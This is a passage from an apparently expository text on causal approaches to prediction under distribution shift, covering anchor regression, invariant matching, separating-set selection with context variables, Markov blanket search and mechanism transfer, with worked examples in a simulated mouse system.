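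A second result concerns the average target environment rather than the worst one. Suppose Z equals γY plus noise, and each environment draws its own γ at random. If γ has mean zero, regressing on the causes gives an expected error no higher than regressing on all the variables. If the mean is not zero, this is guaranteed only when γ varies enough between environments. When environments are similar, discarding variables may not help. On the School dataset, a standard benchmark, the method of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues did no better or worse than pooling, and they suspect that the environments differed too little.

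### Invariant risk minimisation

Selecting measured variables makes little sense when the predictors are image pixels. In 2019, Arjovsky and colleagues proposed *invariant risk minimisation*, which *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) describes as extending invariant causal prediction to learned features. A model learns to compute features from the raw data so that the probability of the outcome given those features is the same in every source environment. This requires solving one optimisation problem inside another, which Du and Xiang consider impractical. They also note that the relaxed versions proposed instead behave very differently from the original.

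Learned features also make accidental invariance more likely. Suppose the sources are untreated mice and mice given a drug that adds 3 to X and, separately, 3 to Z. {X} is the only invariant subset of the variables, but the combination Z − 0.875X is also invariant. In both groups, the best prediction from the combination is 0.889 times its value, with an error of 1.00, the same as for X. Neither invariance nor accuracy can therefore distinguish the two features. If a new drug adds 3 to Z alone, the error stays at 1.00 for X but rises to 8.11 for the combination. More varied source environments would show that the combination is not always invariant, but a model with many features to combine may need many such environments.

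### Bounded interventions and anchor regression

An adversary who can destroy any relation outside S is often unrealistically strong. If a drug adds v to Z, the error of X alone is 1.00, and the error of 0.2X + 0.8Z is 0.20 + 0.64v². The combination is therefore better for shifts smaller than about 1.1. For shifts of up to 3, a compromise such as 0.9X + 0.1Z has a lower error than X alone.

Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, examine when such improvements are possible. They define the *causal function* f as the part of the outcome's structural equation that depends on the predictors, which for the mice is simply X. Its error is the variance of the remaining noise, and no intervention on the predictors changes that. The error of any other predictor g is

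E[(f − g)²] + Var(noise) + 2E[noise × (f − g)].

Only the last term can be negative, so g can have lower error than the causal function only if the predictors carry information about the noise, as Z does about V. If the predictors are independent of the hidden influences on Y in at least one possible target, the last term is zero there, and the causal function has the lowest worst-case error. In linear models, the causal function also has the lowest worst-case error if the interventions can make the predictors vary without limit in every direction.

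If the interventions are bounded, another predictor can have a lower worst-case error than the causal function. Christiansen and colleagues show that the mean squared difference between the two functions' predictions is at most four times the noise variance. But the analyst has to know the bound on the interventions, because if they are stronger than expected, the other predictor can do worse than the causal function. Christiansen and colleagues also show that the causal function may be unknown outside the range of the source data unless the analyst assumes something about its shape, for instance that it continues as a straight line.

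*Anchor regression* lets the analyst choose the bound. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, use a variable A, the *anchor*, which affects the system but is not affected by it. It can be a label for the environment, such as a laboratory batch. Let R be the residual, the outcome minus a linear prediction. Anchor regression chooses the coefficients that minimise

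E[(R − E[R | A])²] + γ E[(E[R | A])²].

When A labels environments, E[R | A] is the average residual in each one. The first term measures the errors within environments, and the second measures how far these averages are from zero. The method ignores differences between environments when γ = 0 and is ordinary least squares when γ = 1. Increasing γ further pushes the average residual in every environment towards zero.

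Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, this objective equals the worst-case error over a set of shifts. These shifts act in the same directions as the anchor did in the sources and can be up to √γ times as strong, so a larger penalty protects against larger shifts.

Suppose the mice are in two equal source groups, one given a drug that raises Z by 1 and the other a drug that lowers Z by 1. The table shows each solution's error when a target drug shifts Z by a given amount.

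| γ | Prediction | No shift | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20X + 0.80Z | 0.20 | 0.84 | 2.76 | 5.96 | 23.24 |
| 1 | 0.56X + 0.44Z | 0.36 | 0.56 | 1.15 | 2.14 | 7.47 |
| 5 | 0.84X + 0.16Z | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 1.63 |
| Unlimited | X | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The solution for γ = 5 has the lowest worst-case error for shifts of up to √5, or about 2.2. It still predicts better than X alone for shifts of up to about 3.4, but worse for larger shifts.

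The anchor may also act on the outcome or on hidden variables, a case that methods based on invariant sets generally exclude. If the drugs in the two source groups had shifted Y instead of Z, a very large γ would make Z the prediction. Its error is 0.25 whatever the size v of the shift in Y, while the error of X alone is 1 + v². The causes are the safest predictors only when interventions do not act on the outcome or on hidden variables. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a similar example with a shifted hidden confounder, in which the true causal effect predicts worse than ordinary least squares at every strength of the shift.

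Anchor regression is easy to compute. The analyst multiplies the average of every variable in each environment by √γ, leaves the deviations from those averages unchanged, and runs ordinary least squares. (Anchor data augmentation reuses this transformation to create training examples.) But the guarantee covers only linear models and shifts in directions that the source environments contain, and the source data cannot show how strong future shifts will be.

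*Boosted Control Functions* (Gnecco, Peters and colleagues, 2023) extends the worst-case approach to nonlinear outcome equations, including ones that the data do not fully identify. In its model, the external variables shift the predictors only in certain directions, so variation in the other directions stays the same and still gives reliable information about the hidden confounder.

### Stable relations from a known graph

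Sometimes no useful set of variables is invariant, but part of the mechanism is. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) gives the example of diagnosing lung cancer from records of chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which is not in the data, raises the risk of cancer and leads doctors to prescribe aspirin because of the risk of heart disease. Hospitals differ in how readily they prescribe aspirin to smokers.

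Aspirin use is a collider between the hospital's policy and smoking. Conditioning on it, or on the chest pain it affects, makes the policy informative about smoking and therefore about cancer. The only invariant set is the empty one, and a model that uses no variables predicts the same risk for every patient.

The *surgery estimator* of Subbaswamy and colleagues removes the unstable mechanism instead of the variable. It predicts cancer as if someone had assigned aspirin without regard to smoking:

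P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) × P(pain | cancer, aspirin).

Here, do(aspirin) means that an intervention sets aspirin use to the patient's recorded value. Both factors on the right are the same in every hospital, but their normalised product is not the conditional distribution of cancer given any subset of the recorded variables.

Suppose 10% of patients have cancer, and that among patients on aspirin, 60% of those with cancer and 5% of the others have chest pain. For a patient who has pain despite taking aspirin, the surgery estimator gives a cancer risk of 0.06/(0.06 + 0.045), or 57%. Suppose also that the source hospital prescribes aspirin mainly to smokers, so that 20% of its aspirin users have cancer. An ordinary model trained there would predict 75%, which is correct in that hospital but too high in one that prescribes without regard to smoking, where the surgery estimator's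 57% is correct. That estimate is too low in the source hospital because it ignores the fact that aspirin users there are more likely to smoke.

To use the method, the analyst draws the causal graph and marks the mechanisms that may change. An algorithm then considers intervening on the variables those mechanisms generate while conditioning on different sets of other variables. It keeps the resulting distributions that the source data can determine and chooses the one with the lowest held-out error. If it finds none, no stable estimator of this kind exists. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the method succeeds whenever a search for an invariant set would, and also in some cases where that search finds only the empty set. They also prove that the relation it chooses is the best of all those that transfer without adjustment, but they need additional conditions to prove that it is worst-case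 optimal among all predictors.

The method can even handle a change in the outcome's own mechanism by dropping P(cancer) and keeping only P(pain | cancer, aspirin). The prediction is then stable but may be badly calibrated. In the example, the method would assume a 50% prior probability of cancer and give the same patient a risk of 92%.

In simulations based on the aspirin graph, the surgery estimator had a stable error and predicted better than the empty set, although ordinary least squares did better near the source environments. On public bicycle rental data, where Subbaswamy and colleagues had to guess the graph, the surgery estimator had the lowest error in three of eight tests. Unlike the search for invariant sets, it needs only one source environment, but a mistake in the graph can invalidate the result.

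### When interventions change the outcome's equation

Du and Xiang's method, *invariant matching*, allows the equation for the outcome Y to change and doesn't require a known graph. It needs several labelled source environments and unlabelled data from the target. The method relies on changes in how Y arises also affecting the variables that Y causes.

Suppose the equation for the mice is Y = bX + V, where b differs between environments, and Z = Y + W as before. The best prediction of Y from both variables is 0.2bX + 0.8Z, which is unusable in a new environment where b is unknown. But the regression of Z on X in any environment is bX, and estimating it does not require the outcome. Therefore

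E[Y | X, Z] = 0.2 E[Z | X] + 0.8Z,

and the weights 0.2 and 0.8 are the same in every environment. The analyst regresses Z on X separately in each source and uses the fitted values as an additional predictor of Y in the pooled data. Two sources with different values of b are enough to determine the weights. In the target, the analyst repeats the regression of Z on X and applies the same weights. If b is 1 in a source and 5 in the target, the error stays at 0.20. The unadjusted formula 0.2X + 0.8Z would have an error of 0.84, and X alone would have an error of 17.

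The outcome must have at least one direct effect among the predictors, since otherwise the unlabelled data would not reflect the change. If interventions also act on the predictors, at least one direct effect must be neither intervened on nor downstream of another direct effect that is. If the variance of V changes, the weights 0.2 and 0.8 change too, but Du and Xiang can still recover the prediction of Y from its causes alone, which for the mice is E[Z | X].

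A shorter paper by Du and Xiang, *An Invariant Matching Property for Distribution Generalization under Intervened Response*, tested invariant matching on 500 simulated systems with ten predictors. The changes in the outcome's coefficients were up to five times as large in the target environments as in the source environments. Invariant matching had a lower median error than ordinary least squares, stabilized regression and anchor regression, and its errors varied less. However, it used unlabelled target data, which the other methods did not.

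The requirement that the effect be undisturbed matters in practice. A drug that adds 3 to Y changes the intercept of the outcome's equation. Invariant matching handles this in the same way as a change in b, so its error stays at 0.20, compared with 0.56 for the unadjusted formula. If the drug adds 3 to Z instead, invariant matching wrongly treats the change as a change in Y, and its error is 9.20, compared with 5.96 for the unadjusted formula. We cannot tell from the unlabelled data which drug the mice received.

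## Choosing separating sets when the new environment has no labels

Invariant matching treats an unexplained change in an effect of the outcome as a change in the outcome itself. Magliacane and colleagues start from similar data, with outcomes only in the sources, but they assume that the change of environment does not directly affect the outcome. Their method uses independence tests to try to prove that some set of predictors is safe to use in the target.

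The context variable C1 equals 0 in every source environment and 1 in every target environment. The only missing data are the values of Y where C1 = 1, and the task is to predict them. Other context variables, such as the dose of a second treatment, may vary within both the source and the target cases. The analyst does not need to know the causal graph or what the environments change, and there may be hidden confounders.

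### Recording the environment as a variable

The method relies on *Joint Causal Inference*, a framework that Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen (2016) propose in *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts*. The framework adds a column to the data for each context variable, pools all the datasets, and runs an ordinary graph-learning algorithm on the result. Other methods analyse each dataset separately and then combine the conclusions, but pooling also uses the dependence between context and system variables, which is undetectable in a single dataset whose context never changes.

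Their example is whether violent computer games make pupils aggressive. Hours of play and aggression might be correlated because of a genetic predisposition to both. Suppose some countries have banned the most violent games, and some schools run programmes to encourage social behaviour. If pupils under a ban are less aggressive overall, but just as aggressive as pupils elsewhere who play as much and have the same school programme, the ban works by reducing play. That means play affects aggression. If a shared predisposition explained the correlation instead, pupils who still play a lot despite a ban would tend to be strongly predisposed, and so more aggressive than equally heavy players elsewhere.

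This reasoning depends on what the analyst can assume about the context variables. Magliacane and colleagues adopt three assumptions from the framework:

- *Exogeneity*, already part of the definition of a context variable, means that the system does not affect it.
- *Randomisation* means that no hidden variable affects both a context variable and the system. This would fail if a technician gave the drug to the mice that looked healthiest.
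- *Genericity* means that context variables do not cause one another but share hidden causes, such as the design of the experiment. The algorithm then draws no causal conclusions from the way the experimenter combined the treatments.

Mooij and colleagues regard exogeneity as the most important of the three assumptions, and say that some applications can do without the other two. A randomised trial is a simple special case with one context variable, the random assignment. They show that invariant causal prediction also fits the framework.

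### What must stay the same in the target

Prediction in the target requires three further assumptions. The first is that the data are Markov and faithful to a causal graph that includes the context variables. Faithfulness now also rules out exact cancellation between different effects of the same drug.

The second assumption is that every conditional independence in the source that involves Y, whether Y is one of the variables compared or one of those held fixed, also holds in the target. Suppose two measurements, X1 and X3, are independent given Y in untreated mice. The assumption fails if the drug activates a pathway through which X1 affects X3 directly. But the target may have additional independences, so a perfect intervention that cuts X3 off from Y is acceptable. Magliacane and colleagues prove that the assumption follows from a stronger but more intuitive one, that source and target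 data are each Markov and faithful to the same graph of the remaining variables.

The third assumption is that C1 has no direct effect on Y, meaning no effect that bypasses the other measured variables. A drug that changes Y solely through X1 satisfies this assumption only if X1 is measured. Measuring more variables therefore makes the assumption easier to satisfy. Magliacane and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for gene knockouts.

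The data can sometimes confirm this third assumption. Suppose X3 is an effect of Y, and X3 has the same distribution in treated and untreated mice with the same X1. If the drug had acted directly on Y, X3 would have changed too. But if the drug also acts on X3, this check cannot confirm the assumption, and the analyst has to justify it in some other way.

Together, the three assumptions let the analyst draw conclusions about the whole graph from the source data. If two variables are independent given a set S in the source, and Y is among the variables involved, the second assumption implies that they are also independent given S in the target. They are therefore independent given S and C1 in the pooled data, and faithfulness then implies that S and C1 block every path between them. Similarly, a dependence in the source implies an open path.

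### Transfer bias and incomplete information bias

Let Ŷ⁰(A) be the regression of Y on a set of predictors A in the source, and let Ŷ¹(A) be the same regression in the target. The best possible prediction in the target is Ŷ¹(all), which uses every available variable. An analyst who uses Ŷ⁰(A) instead makes a total error of

Ŷ¹(all) − Ŷ⁰(A) = [Ŷ¹(A) − Ŷ⁰(A)] + [Ŷ¹(all) − Ŷ¹(A)].

The first bracket is the *transfer bias*, which comes from using the source regression when the target regression is different. The second is the *incomplete information bias*, which comes from using only some of the variables. The equation adds and subtracts Ŷ¹(A).

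If A is a separating set, it blocks every path between C1 and Y. The Markov assumption then implies that Y has the same distribution given A in source and target, so the two regressions are identical and the transfer bias is zero. Magliacane and colleagues add that the expected squared error is the same in source and target. This requires a further condition, for example that Y varies equally around the regression for all values of A. If Y is more variable in mice with a high X1, a drug that raises X1 will increase the error even though the regression is still correct.

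A small system shows how large the two biases can be. Let Y = X1 + V and X3 = Y + W, where X1 and V each have variance 1 and W has variance 0.1. This is the chain from the earlier mouse examples, but with less noise in X3. In the target, a drug directly adds 2 to X1 and 3 to X3, so the average of Y rises by 2 and the average of X3 by 5.

In the source, the regression on X1 alone gives X1, the regression on X3 alone gives 0.952X3, and the regression on both gives 0.091X1 + 0.909X3. In the target, the last three columns of the table add up to the total error because the incomplete information bias averages to zero for any given values of the chosen predictors.

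| Predictors | Source error | Target error | Unavoidable noise | Incomplete information | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0 |
| X3 | 0.095 | 7.72 | 0.091 | 0.004 | 7.63 |
| X1 and X3 | 0.091 | 7.53 | 0.091 | 0 | 7.44 |

Using X1 alone increases the source error elevenfold, but it is by far the best of the three in the target. The combination predicts an average Y of 4.73, when the true average is 2. If the drug added less than about 1.05 to X3, the combination would be the better choice despite its transfer bias.

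### Why the data cannot test separation directly

Testing whether {X1} is a separating set would mean comparing Y in treated and untreated mice with the same X1, but Y is missing in all the treated mice. The assumption about independences in the target does not solve this problem by itself, because it covers only independences that do not involve C1.

The remaining data may not be enough to settle the question either. Independence tests on the source data cannot distinguish the chain X1 → Y → X3, the reversed chain X1 ← Y ← X3 and the fork X1 ← Y → X3. With Gaussian noise, the drug can also affect X1 and X3 in ways that produce exactly the same target data under each graph, with X1 averaging 2 and X3 averaging 5. But the graphs imply very different values of the missing outcome. The table gives the average of Y in the target and the errors of three source regressions.

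| True graph | Average of Y | Error using X1 | Error using X3 | Error using no predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 → Y → X3 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 7.72 | 6.00 |
| X1 ← Y ← X3 | 4.76 | 8.63 | 0.10 | 24.68 |
| X1 ← Y → X3 | 0.00 | 5.00 | 22.77 | 2.00 |

The separating set is {X1} for the chain, {X3} for the reversed chain and the empty set for the fork. Each has the lowest error in its row, but an analyst with only these data cannot tell which row applies.

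### How a second context variable identifies a separating set

Suppose the mice also received varying amounts of a dietary supplement, recorded as C2. Magliacane and colleagues prove that {X1} is a separating set if the source data have these three properties:

- C2 and Y are dependent when nothing is held fixed.
- C2 and Y are independent given X1.
- C2 and X3 are independent given Y.

The proof rules out every other route by which the drug could affect the outcome:

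1. Since holding X1 fixed removes the dependence between C2 and Y, C2 must also be dependent on X1. The system does not affect C2, and no hidden variable affects both, so C2 must affect X1.
2. The path from C2 therefore reaches X1 through an incoming arrow. Holding X1 fixed can block that path only if it leaves X1 through an outgoing arrow, so X1 affects Y. X1 and Y cannot also share a hidden cause, because X1 would then be a collider, and holding it fixed would make C2 and Y dependent.
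3. X3 cannot be a cause of Y. If it lay on the path from C2 to Y, C2 and X3 would still be dependent given Y. If it were a separate cause, Y would be a collider between it and X1, and holding Y fixed would make C2 and X3 dependent.
4. The drug has no direct effect on Y by assumption, and it cannot act through X3. It can therefore affect Y only through X1, and holding X1 fixed blocks that route. If both the drug and Y affect X3, then X3 is a collider, which blocks that path as long as X3 is not a predictor.

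The supplement resolves the ambiguity in the table. In the reversed chain and the fork, C2 and Y cannot be dependent overall but independent given X1, whichever variables C2 affects.

Without the last of the three properties, the conclusion could be wrong. Suppose X1 and X3 are separate causes of Y, the supplement acts on X1, and the drug acts on X3. The supplement still changes Y only through X1, so the first two properties hold. But the drug changes Y through X3, so {X1} is not a separating set.

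The same reasoning can rule out {X1, X3} in the worked system. X3 is 3 higher in treated mice than in untreated mice with the same X1, and this comparison does not require Y. Since the drug has no direct effect on Y, it must have acted on X3. The supplement also changes X3, but not when Y is held fixed, so X3 must be an effect of Y. X3 is therefore a collider between the drug and Y, so {X1, X3} is not a separating set.

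This is also the earlier counterexample to the assumption of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues. The supplement acts only on X1, so the regression on X1 and X3 is the same at every dose, and their method would choose it.

### From independence tests to a prediction

Magliacane and colleagues do not work out every possible case by hand. They give the test results and the assumptions to a logic solver, which searches for a proof automatically. The algorithm has four steps:

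1. Rank all subsets of the predictors by their error on the source data. They use random forests, which average many decision trees.
2. Run conditional independence tests. Those involving Y use only source data, and those without Y use the pooled data.
3. Go through the ranked subsets, starting with the most accurate, and use the solver to check whether each one separates C1 from Y.
4. Predict Y from the first subset that passes. If none passes, make no prediction.

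The solver may prove that a set is separating, prove that it is not, or do neither. It can prove neither when the set is separating in some of the possible graphs but not in others, as in the example without the supplement. The algorithm then moves on to the next set.

With finite data, some tests give wrong results, and the results can contradict one another. The solver therefore weights each result by the strength of the evidence and finds the graph that minimizes the total weight of the results it contradicts. It does this twice, first assuming that the set is separating and then assuming that it is not. The set passes if the minimum total is lower under the first assumption. As the sample grows, the probability of a wrong decision falls to zero, provided that the independence tests are reliable in large samples.

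Covariate shift may still affect the final regression. In the worked example, the drug raises X1 by two standard deviations, so many target mice have X1 values that are rare in the source. Magliacane and colleagues recommend a regression method designed for covariate shift.

### How the method performed in simulations

Magliacane and colleagues generated 200 random linear models with Gaussian noise, each with three system variables, two context variables and up to two hidden confounders. They simulated one environment without interventions and two with soft interventions, then randomly chose which intervention would define the target and which system variable would be the outcome. They never let C1 act directly on Y, which guaranteed that this assumption held. They also never let a context variable act directly on all three system variables.

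With 1,000 records per environment and large interventions, the method made a prediction in 121 of the 200 models. In those models it generally predicted better than the baseline, which used the subset with the lowest source error whether or not it was separating. The comparison leaves out the other 79 models, where the baseline could still predict.

The method's advantage over the baseline depended on the size of the interventions, which the simulations varied by a factor of 1,000. At the smallest setting, a typical intervention changed a variable by about one standard deviation of its noise. The method did worse than the baseline there because the transfer bias was so small that avoiding it did not make up for the lost information. As the interventions grew, the method overtook the baseline and its lead increased. Its accuracy was low with 100 records per environment and improved substantially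 with 1,000, because the independence tests became more reliable.

The original implementation could handle only about seven variables on a laptop, and Magliacane and colleagues expected faster solvers to add only a few more. Seven variables can form more than a billion directed acyclic graphs, even without hidden confounders.

### What to do when no set passes

Refusing to predict is reasonable if a wrong answer would be harmful and someone can measure the outcome instead. If a prediction is necessary, the analyst can fall back on another method and accept the risk of transfer bias. *Robust Causal Domain Adaptation in a Simple Diagnostic Setting* (van Ommen, 2019) proposes a more systematic approach. When the data do not identify the target distribution, the analyst finds all the target distributions consistent with the data and chooses the action with the best worst-case result across them.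 The paper works this out for one diagnostic problem.

Suppose the chain, the reversed chain and the fork are the only possible graphs in the example without the supplement. The formula 0.09X1 + 0.91X3 − 2.35 then has the lowest worst-case error. Its error is 0.24 if the chain is correct and 5.76 if either of the other graphs is. Using X1 alone could give an error as high as 8.63. A guarantee of at most 5.76 is still weak, since a constant prediction would have an error of only 2 in the source.

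A few labelled target cases would help much more. Kostin and colleagues start with every set of predictors that could be invariant given what the analyst knows, and train a regression on each using the source data. Without hidden confounders, an analyst who knows the graph and which mechanisms changed needs only one set, because a single invariant set predicts best. With hidden confounders and d predictors, there can be up to 2^(d/4) invariant sets that cannot be enlarged without losing invariance, or 1,024 for forty predictors.

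Their procedure trains an ordinary regression on half of the labelled target cases and discards every candidate whose predictions differ too much from that regression's. This protects against using a source regression that is worse than one trained on the target alone. The procedure then uses the other half to determine a weighted combination of the remaining candidates, drops those too far from this combination, recalculates it and repeats.

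With enough source data and limited covariate shift, the procedure can match the best of m candidates if that candidate's target error is lower than every other candidate's by at least about log(m)/n, where n is the number of labelled target cases. Kostin and colleagues prove that no method can reliably exploit much smaller differences. In the table of possible graphs, the separating set's error is at least 3 lower than each alternative's. A few labelled mice might therefore be enough to choose correctly, but the theorem doesn't give an exact number because it includes an unspecified constant.

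### Searching only near the outcome

Javidian, Pandey and Jamshidi (2021), in *Scalable Causal Domain Adaptation*, prove that the search for the best separating sets can be restricted to the outcome's *Markov blanket*, the smallest set of variables that makes the outcome independent of all the others. Without hidden confounders, the blanket consists of the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Hidden confounders can add further variables, but Javidian and colleagues prove that several standard algorithms still find the blanket.

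The Scalable Causal Transfer Learning algorithm first estimates the blanket. If the blanket contains no context variable, the algorithm uses all of it to predict. Otherwise, it tests whether the outcome is independent of the context variables given each subset of the blanket. Among the subsets that pass, it chooses the one with the lowest source error. With n variables and a blanket of size k, the number of tests is on the order of n + 2^k instead of 2^n. For twenty variables and a blanket of five, that is about fifty tests instead of a million.

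The assumptions also differ from those of Magliacane and colleagues. One requirement is weaker, because independences in which Y appears only in the conditioning set no longer have to carry over to the target. But no context variable may act directly on Y, whereas Magliacane and colleagues exclude only a direct effect of C1. The supplement in the earlier example could therefore not act directly on Y.

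The most important difference is that the context variable C1 is always 0 in the worked system's source data. The drug and Y both affect X3, so the true blanket of Y is {X1, X3, C1}, but an algorithm given only source data cannot detect that C1 belongs there. It would find {X1, X3}, which contains no context variable, and use both predictors, with a target error of 7.53. Javidian and colleagues acknowledge that the true blanket cannot be found in this situation and suggest using some labelled target cases or a method for missing data. The algorithm is therefore better suited to a context variable, such as age, that already varies in the source and only has a different distribution in the target.

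The algorithm is clearly faster than the exhaustive search of Magliacane and colleagues, which crashed after 72 hours without producing a result on a simulated dataset with twelve variables. In simulations with up to twenty variables, including ones with severe shifts, the faster algorithm was usually at least as accurate as other ways of selecting predictors. In some Gaussian settings, including one with no shift, several non-causal methods had slightly lower errors, but most of these differences were not statistically significant. With only fifty records, the algorithm sometimes estimated the blanket incorrectly, although in one such case it still found a valid separating set.

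The results on real data are harder to interpret. Javidian and colleagues used records of 520 people from a hospital in Bangladesh to predict diabetes, training on patients under fifty and testing on older ones. In their introductory example, a model with four symptoms had a mean squared error of 0.29, and one with only delayed healing and partial paralysis had 0.221. Giving every patient a 50% probability of diabetes would produce an error of 0.25, so the first model did worse than this constant guess and the second only slightly better. The causal graph was also a guess, and it treated these two symptoms as causes of diabetes. In a fuller comparison on the same data, the algorithm had higher average accuracy than the alternatives.

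The largest test used DNA measurements from 334 people to predict a diagnosis of colorectal cancer, training on men and testing on women. The full dataset has about 400,000 variables, and the tests used the 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 ranked most important. Javidian and colleagues calculated that ranking from the complete dataset, including the women in the test set. With 100,000 variables, the algorithm selected 80 and was 96.3% accurate, compared with 91.3% for a model that used all 100,000. AdaBoost, a standard non-causal method, reached 96.9%. The algorithm's accuracy was only 88.1% when it used a different method to estimate the blanket.

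This experiment probably did not test the causal part of the algorithm. Checking every subset of a blanket with 80 variables would take more than 10²⁴ tests, so the algorithm must have found no context variable in the blanket and returned the whole blanket, which is ordinary variable selection.

### Compressing the Markov blanket

*Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation*, a 2026 paper by Javidian, uses the outcome's entire Markov blanket instead of searching for separating subsets. It assumes that the outcome's distribution given the blanket is the same in source and target. An *information bottleneck* compresses the blanket into a summary that retains what is useful for predicting the outcome. The method needs one labelled source environment and a known or estimated blanket. It has an exact version for linear Gaussian data and uses a neural network in other cases. With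 only one outcome, the summary in the exact version amounts to the ordinary least-squares prediction from the blanket.

In the paper's main example, a group of variables C causes the outcome, and many other variables are noisy copies of the same signal that change sign in the target. The version restricted to the blanket, which here is C, explained 82% of the variance in the target, while the version using all the variables did far worse than predicting the average. With unlimited data, the unrestricted version would also ignore the copies, since they add nothing once C is known. The difference therefore comes from the difficulty of estimating the right weights when there are many irrelevant variables.

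On a simulated genetic network with 64 variables, the exact version explained 57% of the variance after large shifts in three of them, and the neural version explained 12%. Systems of this size are much larger than the original logic solver could handle, but handling them requires a much stronger assumption. This assumption holds if the drug acts only on X1, and fails if the drug also acts on X3. The blanket without C1 is {X1, X3}, so the exact version would have the same target error as the ordinary regression on both, 7.53. The paper's proposed check of the assumption, comparing prediction errors in the source and target, is impossible when the target outcomes are missing.

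We can also avoid this error by correcting X3 instead of discarding it. If the chain is X1 → Y → X3 and the drug does not directly affect Y, we can infer from the unlabelled data that the drug added 3 to X3. Subtracting 3 from X3 before applying the source regression reduces the target error to 0.091. This correction requires a model of how X3 arises, as well as knowledge of which variables are safe to use.

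## Estimating the structural equations and generating new training data

In the last example, correcting X3 for the drug's effect required the equation that produces X3 from Y. Mechanism transfer estimates all the equations at once in their reduced form, a function f that maps noise terms to complete records. All environments share f, and only the distributions of the noise terms may differ. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls this kind of change "independent-component shift".

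The assumption allows changes that would make a search for an invariant set fail. Suppose X = U and Y = X + V, where V is usually near zero in the sources but near either −3 or 3 in the target. The distribution of Y given X then has one peak in the sources and two in the target, so {X} is not invariant, even though f has not changed. However, the method needs labelled target cases, because it can recover the noise terms only from complete records.

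### The three steps, with three target cases

1. Estimate f from the labelled source data.
2. Apply the inverse of f to each labelled target case to recover its noise terms. Then form every possible combination of these terms, taking each one from any of the cases.
3. Apply f to each combination to produce an artificial record, and train an ordinary predictor on the results.

Suppose there are three labelled target mice and the first step has correctly found that X = U and Y = X + V.

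| Mouse | X | Y | U = X | V = Y − X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 4 | −1 |

Combining each value of U with each value of V gives nine records. X equals U in each record, and the next table gives the values of Y.

| | V from A (1) | V from B (3) | V from C (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U from A (1)** | **2** | 4 | 0 |
| **U from B (2)** | 3 | **5** | 1 |
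| **U from C (4)** | 5 | 7 | **3** |

The original mice are on the diagonal. A regression on those three gives Y = 3 + 0.14X, because the mouse with the highest X happens to have the lowest V, which hides most of the effect of X. In the nine records, every U occurs with every V, so this chance correlation disappears and the regression gives Y = 1 + X. The slope comes from f, and the intercept is the average of the three target values of V.

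With n target cases and D variables, including the outcome, there are n^D combinations. The test that Teshima and colleagues ran on national gasoline consumption had six cases and four variables, which give 1,296 combinations. Thirty cases with twenty variables would give more than 10²⁹, so the analyst would have to draw a random sample. Sampling seems to lose little, since 30 sampled combinations improved predictions about as much as 900 did in a simulation in Teshima's doctoral thesis, *Causal Machine Learning from Small Data*.

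### Estimating f with a classifier

The first step, which is the hardest, uses *nonlinear independent component analysis* to try to recover independent noise terms from variables that mix them together. Teshima and colleagues use a version called *generalised contrastive learning*, which Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) introduced in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*.

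This version trains a classifier to tell whether a source record is paired with its correct environment label or with a wrong one chosen at random. The classifier passes the record through a candidate for the inverse of f, which produces D numbers. It then scores each number separately with the label and adds up the D scores. Training adjusts the scoring functions and the candidate inverse together.

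Scoring each number separately pushes the classifier towards the true noise terms. When the noise terms are independent, the evidence that a record came from one environment rather than another is a sum with one contribution from each noise term. (The contribution of f cancels out because the environments share it.) Suppose the noise in the mouse example is Gaussian with mean zero, and the variances of U and V differ between two environments. The evidence then depends on U² and V². The term V² = (Y − X)² includes the product XY, which cannot be written as a function of X plus a function of Y. A classifier that scores X and Y − X separately can therefore do better than one that scores X and Y separately.

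The candidate must be easy to invert, so Teshima and colleagues use Glow, a neural network made of invertible layers. One kind of layer leaves some of its inputs unchanged and uses them to scale and shift the others. To reverse the layer, the network recalculates the scale and shift from the unchanged inputs and undoes them. The equation Y = X + V has this form, with X unchanged and V shifted by X. Teshima's thesis includes a proof that networks of this type can approximate a large class of smooth invertible functions as closely as desired.

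### Why recombining noise terms helps

Teshima and colleagues' first theorem assumes that f is known exactly. For any fixed predictor, the average loss over all n^D combinations is then an unbiased estimate of the predictor's expected loss in the target. No other unbiased estimate has a lower variance, whatever the distributions of the noise terms.

When the noise variables U and V are independent, their values are paired in the sample by chance, so the pairing adds no information about the target beyond what is in the separate lists of values. An estimate that depends on the pairing therefore has unnecessary variance, and averaging over all the pairings removes it. The averaged estimate can't be improved further because, when the noise distributions could be anything, it is the only unbiased function of the separate lists.

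For example, suppose U and V are standard Gaussian and the predictor always predicts zero. Its squared error is Y² = U² + V² + 2UV, and the ordinary average of this error over n cases has variance 8/n. Recombining replaces the average of UV with the average of U times the average of V, which reduces the total variance to 4/n + 4/n². With three cases, the variance falls from 2.67 to 1.78. As n grows, the ratio of the new variance to the ordinary one approaches one half but stays above it, because recombining creates no new noise values and so doesn't change the variance of the averages of U² and V².

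### What an error in f costs

Suppose the first step wrongly estimates the equation as Y = 1.5X + V. The recovered values of V for the three target mice are then 0.5, 2 and −3. Recombination still reproduces the original mice, but the other six records are wrong. For example, the U from mouse C and the V from mouse B give Y = 8 instead of the correct 7. The regression on all nine records has a slope of exactly 1.5, and it would still be 1.5 with a thousand target mice.

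The second theorem gives a bound on the combined effect of such errors and of having few target cases. Let R be the expected loss in the target, ĝ the predictor trained on the artificial records, and g\* the best predictor of the chosen type. With probability at least 1 − δ − δ′,

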